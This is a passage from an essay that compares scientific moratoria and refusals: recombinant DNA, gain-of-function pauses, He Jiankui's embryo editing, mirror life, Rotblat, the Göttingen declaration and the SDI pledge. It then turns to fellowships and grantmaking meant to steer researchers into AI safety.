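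The scientists kept most of the control. Legislators at every level proposed legal controls in the 1970s, according to the National Library of Medicine. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977, although the library says none of the proposals became law. The city council had halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT the year before and asked a panel of ordinary residents to study it. The panel recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions.

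Defenders of Asilomar reply that the meeting achieved something only because its question was narrow. Biologists could agree within months on how to contain *E. coli*, but they would not have agreed in four days on the ethics of altering human beings, which nobody could yet do, and the experiments would have gone ahead in the meantime. The defenders also point out that journalists attended the meeting.

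This is a good defence of the letter, which had to be quick, but a weaker one of the following year, when the NIH committee still consisted almost entirely of scientists even though there was time to involve other people. The example of the Cambridge panel suggests that outsiders could have handled the subject and would have reached much the same conclusion about safety, so the scientists' answer was probably not just self-serving.

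### The bird flu pause

In 2011 two virologists, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Their critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that someone would copy it.

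In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with strains that already were more transmissible. They would continue to study how easily natural strains spread. The pause lasted about a year, and the researchers ended it in January 2013. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government issued new rules for such work the following month, and scientists who depended on American funding had to wait for them.

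The virologists gave up less than Berg's group had. They had already done the experiments that caused the controversy, and journals published both papers during the pause. They also set a date for resuming work, but no condition that had to be met first. The pause was meant to give governments and the public time to discuss the research. After 60 days nobody could say whether it had achieved this, so the researchers extended it.

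### The American funding pause

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for a wider group of experiments. The halt covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Officials asked researchers who already had grants to stop this work voluntarily.

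The pause did not cover tests on natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. NIH identified 21 affected projects but eventually let ten of them continue. In some of these, scientists were trying to adapt the MERS virus to mice, because ordinary mice do not catch it and the researchers needed sick animals to test treatments on.

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the government had a new procedure for weighing the risks and benefits of each proposal. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories were among the first to get approval under it.

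Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, doubts that everyone stopped. She told Zadeh that many papers appeared as soon as the pause ended, and that work seemed to have gone on in the background. This could have happened without anyone breaking the rules. Nearly half of the affected projects had exemptions, researchers could spend three years writing up older experiments, and laboratories with other funders were not bound by the pause. But her observation does show that a funding pause does not necessarily stop research.

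### American policy since May 2025

By 2025 the government had written another oversight policy, due to take effect that May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month President Trump issued an executive order calling for a stricter one. The order directed the White House science office to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It also set deadlines for new domestic rules.

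The deadlines passed without a new policy. In September 2025 Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) that he was very disappointed. The magazine also reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

The policy finally appeared in July 2026. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes in a biological agent, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment and re-creating an extinct one, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned for years against experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*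 (2026), he reads it as banning such experiments.

Doubtful cases can still be funded after a review by the institution, the funding agency and an independent body. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal support for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Agencies had up to 120 days, until November 2026, to explain how they would apply the policy.

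How strict the policy is will depend on those explanations. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, while the new policy applies to any biological agent, so a researcher has to predict both what an experiment will do and whether the result would harm society. This covers viruses that a list would miss, but makes it much harder to tell in advance what is forbidden.

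The government still influences research mainly through funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research, apart from work with certain listed agents and toxins. The 2026 policy also requires institutions with federal grants to monitor some of their other research. Companies without such grants remain largely free to choose what research they do.

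### He Jiankui and the private objections

Scientists also asked for restraint in editing human embryos. By 2013 they had CRISPR, which let them change DNA at a chosen place far more easily and precisely than earlier methods did. A change made in an embryo would affect the whole person and that person's descendants. In 2015 leading scientists publicly called for a moratorium on creating babies from edited embryos until there was agreement on how to do it safely and ethically.

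He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead. He wanted to create children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. He did not keep this entirely secret. Over two years he told several American scientists, most of whom objected in private:

- In 2016 he told Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, that he intended to do it. Quake advised him to get ethical approval.
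- In February 2018 he told Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, that a hospital ethics committee had approved the plan. Porteus told him it was reckless and urged him to consult senior scientists in China.
- In April 2018 he wrote to Quake and to Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, that a woman was pregnant. Mello replied that he was putting the child's health at risk and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser.

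William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, also spent many hours discussing the ethics of embryo editing with He Jiankui and came to suspect what he was doing. The woman gave birth to twin girls that autumn. The public learned about them from journalists in late November, just before an international meeting on genome editing in Hong Kong.

Pollack's private warning had worked on Berg, who shared the worry and was responsible for the people most at risk. He Jiankui believed that his experiments would win him a Nobel Prize, Zadeh reports. His critics spoke to him separately, so he never faced them together, and he could find encouragement elsewhere. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, worked with him on the project. He Jiankui could also argue that experts did not reject the idea outright, because in 2017 the US National Academies had said that editing embryos might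 be permissible under strict conditions. None of his critics funded his work or had authority over it, so they could only express disapproval.

None of the scientists He Jiankui had confided in raised the alarm, partly because the conversations were confidential. Someone who has argued with a colleague for an hour can also easily believe that the colleague has listened. It was also unclear whom to tell. There was no international body to which an American scientist could report a Chinese one, and the American might not have known which Chinese office was responsible. Quake had also told He to seek approval, and He claimed to have it, though Chinese investigators later concluded that the ethics documents were forged.

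Raising the alarm would have done the most good before April 2018, when Quake and Porteus knew of the plan and no one was pregnant yet. By the time Mello heard, the first pregnancy had begun, and publicity could have harmed the woman. A report could still have prevented the second pregnancy, which had begun by the time He appeared in Hong Kong.

A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer calls the case a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew and did not stop him. In 2019 some scientists called again for a global moratorium on births from edited embryos, but many colleagues thought it unnecessary or unhelpful. Reports from the National Academies and the World Health Organization (WHO) later set out conditions for clinical use instead of strictly recommending a moratorium.

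### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses just one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. None exists, but biologists can already make some of the parts, including mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. These parts are useful in medicine because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down.

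In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. One of their favourites was a mirror bacterium, according to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Later that year a team that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, won about $4 million in grants to work towards mirror life. Adamala thought anyone who could build a mirror cell would understand every step needed to make life.

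Five years later she helped lead a warning against it. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called in *Science* for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria. They published a 299-page technical report with the article.

They argued that the property that makes mirror molecules useful could make a mirror bacterium impossible to stop. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and amoebas and other small creatures that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. Most antibiotics are also handed, so they would probably have little effect. The bacterium could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it from soil or sea.

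A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, since it could not digest most of the molecules in other organisms. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and glycerol is common in the environment and in the body. Even if the bacterium grew slowly, it could become very numerous if nothing killed it. If it divided only once a week and none of its descendants died, there would be more than a million of them after 20 weeks, as long as their food lasted.

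### How the scientists changed their minds

Nobody ordered Adamala to stop, and she told Zadeh that she changed her mind very gradually. Concern about mirror cells began with people who were not trying to build them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, started funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Someone at Open Philanthropy had suggested that he look at mirror life. Esvelt was already known for developing gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population, and for arguing against their hasty use.

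He read about immunology and how microbes compete, and became alarmed. Because he was not an expert in all these fields, he looked for someone who could tell him he was wrong. In February 2022 he explained the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, who was troubled too, Ornes recounts. Synthetic biologists similarly grew less enthusiastic as they described their plans to people in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

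Adamala and her colleagues had been thinking mainly about whether they could build a mirror cell. Ecologists and immunologists asked what would happen to it afterwards. This was more like scientific criticism than like the warnings He Jiankui received, which were that his plan was wrong. Adamala and her colleagues could check the chain of claims about nutrients, predators and immunity for themselves. They were also not close to building a mirror cell, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished project.

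### Who disagrees

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He expects a mirror bacterium to do badly, because it would face fierce competition from natural organisms and could not use most of their food. He also worries that a ban 25 years in advance would prevent discoveries no one can foresee. Alexander Titus, a member of a US government commission on biotechnology, calls mirror life a "doomsday scenario" that distracts from real threats.

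Ellington's point about food is the strongest scientific objection, and the scientists who issued the warning do not deny that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage. They and Ellington disagree about whether freedom from predators and immune systems would more than make up for it. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, points out that no experiment could settle this completely without creating the organism. But researchers can test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

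Zadeh also notes that Coefficient Giving supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organised much of the discussion. The grantmaker gives special weight to risks, even unlikely ones, that could affect people in the distant future. This may explain why it paid someone to look at mirror life before others did, but not why scientists who had wanted to build mirror cells came to agree.

The dispute with the most practical consequences is over which research to stop. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade trying to build a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could produce mirror drugs far more cheaply. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, one of the scientists behind the warning, says it would also be a giant step towards a living mirror cell. Zhu wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that anxiety should not obscure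 how much remains unknown.

### What funders and governments have done

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had backed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, as a step towards government action.

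Public bodies followed in 2026. In February WHO published questions and answers explaining the danger. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, that called for a global forum to define red lines well before anyone could cross them. In July the United States included mirror organisms in its new list of research barred from federal funding. On 28 and 29 September scientists and policy experts met in Singapore to draft recommendations.

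No binding international ban exists, and a private company could still fund the work. Lentzos wants funders and journals to take over the job of restricting it from the scientists, because researchers need funding and places to publish. She adds that this would stop only legitimate research.

*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria. But the methods that would make it possible are improving. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, an assembly of non-living chemicals that can copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is neither a mirror cell nor fully alive. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that George Church of Harvard, another author of the 2024 article, named SpudCell as one of two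 advances that could bring mirror life closer. The other came from his own laboratory, which has changed how cells build proteins so that the proteins can include non-standard amino acids.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Work to be stopped | Who controlled the money | End condition | What researchers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | NIH, for most American work | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Months of promising work |
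| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Mainly governments | A date, later extended | About a year, after the main results |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Making three kinds of virus more dangerous | The US government | A new review procedure | Up to three years of federal funding |
| Edited embryos, from 2015 | Starting pregnancies with them | No single funder | Agreement on safety and ethics | The chance to be first |
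| Mirror life, from 2024 | Creating a mirror organism | Several public and private funders | None | A goal at least ten years away |

The request not to start pregnancies with edited embryos was narrow and the clearest of the five, since nobody could break it by accident, but one man's defiance defeated it. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories. By 2018 a great many people could use CRISPR, so even if almost all of them had complied, someone would have been willing to try. Anyone calling for a pause in AI research, which Vermeer compares to these moratoria, also has to consider how many people can do the work.

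Control of funding mattered most after scientists had agreed on a rule. Berg's group got its moratorium without threatening anyone's grant, though everyone knew who paid for the research. NIH then used its funding to keep the rules in force for years, even after the original alarm had faded. He Jiankui, by contrast, had no funder who would have stopped him.

End conditions made it easier for researchers to agree to a pause, but also gave them reason to expect that the work would resume. The 1974 condition was a good one because experiments could show whether it had been met. The condition for edited embryos included agreement on ethics, which no experiment could produce, and an impatient scientist could decide for himself that enough people agreed. Opponents of mirror life have set no end condition because they do not want anyone ever to create it. They can ask scientists to give it up permanently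 because mirror molecules made in other ways could serve nearly all the same uses as a living mirror bacterium.

Most of them have also had to give up very little so far. Adamala and Church can still build synthetic cells and alter natural ones, and only the final goal is off limits. Zhu, who is among those warning against a hasty ban, would lose the project he has worked on for ten years if research had to stop short of building a mirror ribosome. In 2025 he thought his laboratory was still years away from building one.

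## Refusing to work on weapons

A scientist who can't persuade colleagues to join a moratorium can still refuse to do the work, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project in 1944. In 1957 eighteen West German scientists announced that they would not help to make nuclear weapons, and in 1985 and 1986 thousands of American academics pledged to refuse money for missile defence research. Such refusals may change little if other people are willing to take the scientists' place.

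### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team under James Chadwick. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using it. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally, as thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany.

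Rotblat was already unhappy about the work, but he stayed for several more months because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he explained in remarks quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up their project, and he asked to go home.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded by showing Chadwick a thick dossier on Rotblat. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to return to Britain, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules, for reasons he said had nothing to do with the project. But the agents had also invented conversations, giving dates that he could easily disprove, and the chief admitted that the dossier was worthless. The chief still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he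 was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of all his research notes and letters had disappeared on the train to New York, and nobody ever found it. He gave up his old line of research for medical physics, and later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Holdren's obituary of him, *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

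### Why his colleagues stayed

Many scientists had joined the project mainly because of Germany, so Rotblat wondered why they did not leave too. He could not ask them once he had announced his departure, but he had talked to some before then and talked to others years later. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with Rotblat that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers.

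Rotblat regarded all these people as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* quotes him as saying that such work "becomes an addiction" and that scientists find the justification afterwards. The article likens him to people who have resigned from AI companies.

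That is a fair description of the curious scientists, but less fair to those who were thinking of Japan. They did not really share Rotblat's doubts, because they thought the bomb still had a purpose. Rotblat was not a complete pacifist, and he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar war.

### The Göttingen declaration

West Germany had no nuclear weapons in 1957, but Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted its new army to have them. That April he called tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, "nothing more than the development of the artillery" (quoted in Kuoppamäki, *50 Years of Anti-Nuke*, 2007). A week later, on 12 April, eighteen well-known physicists and chemists published a reply. They included Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote most of the text,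 according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*.

The scientists accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb helped to keep the peace, but they did not trust it to do so forever. They argued that a small country like Germany would be safest without any nuclear weapons, according to the English translation published by the University of Göttingen. They added that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons, though they continued to support civilian nuclear energy.

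They had other motives too. In *Protest der Physiker*, Lorenz (2011) found that some of them wanted more influence over science policy and better publicity for nuclear physics. He also cites an earlier study by Alexandra Rese, who thought they did not want to be suspected again of helping to build a German bomb. Several of them had worked on uranium for the Nazi government. Weizsäcker had wanted to make a public statement for some time, and later admitted that he smiled when he heard what Adenauer had said, because it gave him his chance.

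The defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, accused the eighteen of doing communism a service. But even conservative newspapers praised them, and with an election five months away, Adenauer invited five of them to the chancellery. He talked for 45 minutes, and two generals explained the military situation. During a break, each scientist walked in the garden with a government representative. Adenauer's press secretary then presented a joint statement he had drafted in advance, and the scientists signed it after making some changes. It no longer contained any particular criticism of the West German government.

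In return the government ruled out nuclear weapons for its army for the next 18 to 24 months. Lorenz notes that it had no decision to make in that period anyway. Adenauer won the election with 50.2 percent of the vote. In March 1958 his party's majority in parliament voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons, and by 1963 the army had launchers for American nuclear warheads, which it could fire only if both countries agreed. Adenauer's government also continued secret talks with France and Italy about making bombs together, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks in 1958.

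Lorenz concludes that West Germany did not get its own bomb because its allies would not allow it, and that the declaration influenced the government for a few months at most. Its effect on public debate lasted longer. Opposition parties raised the issue of nuclear weapons in their election programmes, and in the spring of 1958 about 300,000 people attended rallies against the weapons. In the English summary of his book, *Protest of the physicists* (2011), Lorenz writes that the consequences for the eighteen scientists were mostly positive, because they all became more prominent.

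### The missile defence pledge

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His proposal led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". *Discursive Choices*, a study of scientists' protest against SDI, describes it as a greatly expanded research programme, not a working weapon. In spring 1985 SDI officials began recruiting university researchers. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

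The signatories thought SDI was dangerous and scientifically dubious. According to the text published by the American Physical Society, they also believed the government wanted well-known universities to take part in order to win support in Congress, so anyone who accepted the money would be lending the programme their university's name. Kogut, one of the organisers at Illinois, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the main reason was the fear that space weapons would make nuclear war more likely.

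By May 1986 about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. They included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates. British scientists copied the pledge, and by November 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that received their version had signed it (Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*).

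How much the signatories gave up depended on their field. A physicist who would never have applied for SDI money gave up nothing, but other research money was getting harder to find. In *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a 1985 newspaper report, one professor said that refusing SDI money would probably hurt individual researchers. Signatories also faced some risk of punishment. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he was "not particularly interested" in funding even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims.

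Staff at government and industrial laboratories had more to lose by signing the pledge. They usually could not choose who paid for their work, so for some of them signing would have amounted to promising to resign. A group of scientists wrote a different letter for them, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*).

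SDI's chief scientist, James Ionson, said the pledge would have no impact because most signatories worked in fields that SDI did not need. He had an obvious reason to say so, but researchers' interest in SDI funding supports his claim. In the first months of 1986, his organisation received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could afford to fund only a tenth of them. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell, where the pledge began, told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of the department's faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

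Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress that SDI was a bad idea. This is possible, but the pledge was only one of several protests by scientists at the time, and it is hard to say which of them changed anyone's mind.

### What one refusal changes

The 3,000 proposals illustrate the problem of replaceability, which a simple formula makes more precise. The effect of a refusal is the work the project would have got done with that person minus the work it gets done with the replacement, over the time until it has filled the gap:

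effect of one refusal = (p − r) × t

Here p is the work the person would do each month, r is the work whoever stands in does each month, and t is the number of months until the project finds someone equally good or ends, whichever comes first.

Suppose one engineer leaves a team of 500 who can all do each other's jobs. Her colleagues do half of her work until the project hires someone just as good two months later. The project has lost (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 month of one engineer's work, which the full team can make up in about twenty minutes.

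Suppose the person who leaves is the only one who can design a vital component, and the design needs another 24 months of her time. A less experienced colleague takes over at a quarter of her speed while the project spends five years training someone as good as she was. In those five years the colleague does what she would have done in 15 months, and the new specialist then needs nine months to finish. The design takes 69 months instead of 24, a delay of (1 − 0.25) × 60 = 45 months. If nothing else can proceed without it, the whole project is almost four years late.

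Refusing can also help the project, if the replacement is more capable or more enthusiastic than the person who refused. The formula also leaves out what people do instead. Rotblat's medical research was a benefit of his leaving, whether or not his departure affected the work at Los Alamos. If the replacement comes from another weapons project, that project now has a gap to fill.

Rotblat was much closer to the engineer than to the specialist. Los Alamos had several thousand staff and tested the bomb in July 1945, about seven months after he left, so the project lost at most seven months of one physicist's work.

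The German scientists were harder to replace, but the army did not need them because it was going to use American warheads that had already been designed. The Germans' refusal would have mattered more if the talks with France and Italy had led to a joint bomb. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) took the declaration as a hint that they would not help with a German bomb. Still, France was developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1960, so French experts could probably have done much of what the Germans refused to do.

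SDI did lose at least one rare specialist, though not through the pledge. Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that had inspired the programme, resigned from the Livermore weapons laboratory, told his colleagues he had the flu and went into hiding, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. Livermore could not easily replace him, but his colleagues had presumably learned a good deal from him by then, so his departure probably set the laboratory back less than it would have a few years earlier.

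### Refusals that influence other people

The formula leaves out the effect a refusal has on other people. A refusal can warn them that the work is dangerous, especially if the person refusing knows the work well and has something to lose. Rotblat's departure could have been such a warning, since he had worked on the project and gave up his place in it. The intelligence chief prevented this by making him keep his reasons secret. His colleagues heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, which gave them no reason to question their own decision to stay.

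The eighteen Germans, by contrast, gave up no actual work, but they were widely heard, and their knowledge of nuclear physics made it difficult for Adenauer to dismiss them. They changed what voters and parties talked about but did not change government policy.

The SDI pledge was also partly a signal of opposition to the programme. One physicist complained at an APS meeting that SDI officials were treating participation in the research as support for the programme. If officials did that, every scientist who publicly refused weakened the officials' claim to scientific support, even if somebody else took the grant. But the signal was less clear than the number of signatures suggests. In a survey of 549 APS members, 62 percent opposed deploying a missile defence and 23 percent were in favour, yet 77 percent supported basic laboratory research on it. Many physicists therefore supported at least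 some of the work that the signatories refused to do.

Refusals can also force a project to pay more or accept weaker candidates. SDI did not have to pay more, because it received ten proposals for every one it could fund. It may have had to accept weaker candidates, since more than half of the physicists in the best departments had pledged not to take part. That mattered less than it might have, because the pledge mainly attracted academic physicists and, according to an SDI official, very little of the program's research was basic.

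If enough people refuse, they can create a shortage. Each refusal shrinks the pool of possible replacements, so later refusals do more damage than early ones. If a project needs ten specialists and only twenty exist, it can still fill every post after ten refusals, but each further refusal leaves a post empty. SDI had money for about 300 of its 3,000 proposals, so it could have lost around 2,700 and still had enough projects to fund, although the quality of those projects might have fallen much sooner.

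Someone who refuses early has to hope that others will follow. A public pledge helps because it shows people how many have already signed and can change what colleagues regard as normal. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. A young physicist there who took the money would have been doing something most of his senior colleagues had publicly refused to do. Among the Cornell engineers, many others would have been taking it too.

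### Leaving or staying

People who stay often argue that those who leave lose their influence and leave the project to the least cautious people. This is a reasonable worry about SDI. In the survey of physicists, opposition was strongest among those who said they knew the most about the programme. If those physicists all refused to work on it, the people testing whether it could work would mostly be those who already believed in it.

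In *The Price of Truth and Beauty*, Hairston (1986) thought the Pentagon would be more likely to believe that SDI was unworkable if its own research said so. His example was nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the earth after a nuclear war. The military first dismissed the idea because it came from university scientists, several of whom were known supporters of arms control. It began to take the idea seriously only when a Pentagon-funded study reached the same conclusion.

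But an insider can use this advantage only if he is free to speak. Hicks's remark to the Senate suggested that a researcher who took Pentagon money and then criticised the Pentagon might not get any more funding. Someone who stays in order to object can easily keep putting off his objections, since each one puts his position at risk.

This seems to have happened at Los Alamos. Rotblat's colleagues who wanted to see the test first had only three weeks between the test at Alamogordo and the bombing of Hiroshima to debate how to use the bomb. Those who preferred to wait for peace could no longer affect its use against Japan. Rotblat did not prevent the bombing either, but as one physicist among thousands he probably gave up little influence by leaving, and he was able to campaign against nuclear weapons for decades afterward.

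The German scientists could refuse weapons work without giving up their jobs. Hahn, Weizsäcker and other members of a working group that advised the government on nuclear physics had first tried to change the government's mind by talking privately to Strauss, but failed. They got a meeting with Adenauer only after they went to the newspapers. Even then, the meeting helped him more than them, because he ended the day with a statement that made it look as if they agreed with him.

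## Attempts to steer AI researchers

People who worry about AI usually divide research on it into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research, which tries to keep them from doing harm. Most organised attempts to steer AI researchers aim to get more of them into safety research, usually by recruiting people early in their careers. Researchers have also protested, resigned and signed open letters, and at least one company has paid departing staff not to work for its competitors.

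### Fellowships in safety research

MATS, one of the best-known routes into safety research, is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online, and offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. By the time it advertised its autumn programme, MATS had trained more than 500 researchers. It said that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded safety startups.

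The managers of the American programmes for Soviet weapons scientists rarely had such a figure, since they counted the people they paid but could seldom say what those people did afterwards. Even so, the 80 percent doesn't show how many careers MATS changed, because someone who applies to a safety fellowship already wants to work on safety, and many fellows might have entered the field without it.

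MATS' 2025 survey of its alumni has the same weakness. Only 123 people answered, and those who had done well were probably the most likely to reply. MATS treats the answers as an upper bound on the programme's effect. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps alumni get jobs, but the field gains less than they do if other qualified applicants would otherwise have been hired.

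MATS could measure its effect much better than the Science Centers did. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers. Each mentor or team of mentors ranked its applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer and the first to miss out should be similar in ability and motivation, as were the physicists who narrowly met or narrowly missed George Soros's publication requirement. MATS could compare what the two were doing a few years later.

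Career choices are also common enough to compare, unlike defections by weapons scientists. Suppose that 80 percent of 120 fellows went into safety work, compared with 60 percent of 120 closely matched people from the waiting lists. The 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. MATS might need several years of applicants to find that many close matches.

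AI companies run their own fellowships. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. They work for four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities, choosing among projects that mentors suggest, with about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 65 percent of fellows have published work from the programme, and more than 35 percent of fellows in past cohorts took full-time safety jobs at Anthropic.

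OpenAI announced a similar fellowship on 6 April 2026, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows can work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement appeared hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a five-month fellowship for outsiders is a poor substitute for permanent teams that can see what the company is building.

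Much of the money for recruiting safety researchers comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that also funded early work on the dangers of mirror life. The team responsible for this work, which staff call capacity building, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by one of its members. The essay argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field can nearly double the good done in a single career.

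This depends on how easily people can be persuaded. In 2023 the team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60 percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, at 20 percent. The question was open-ended, so respondents named these groups unprompted. But the survey covered only people whose recruitment had succeeded or seemed likely to, so it left out those who attended the same university groups but chose other careers, such as banking.

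### Whether the training helps capabilities research

Critics worry that these programmes also train people for capabilities research. Safety and capabilities research require many of the same skills, and the companies that build the most powerful systems employ people to do both. In 2023 MATS called this a real and important concern.

A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay responded with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each field, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the programme's graduates went into capabilities research.

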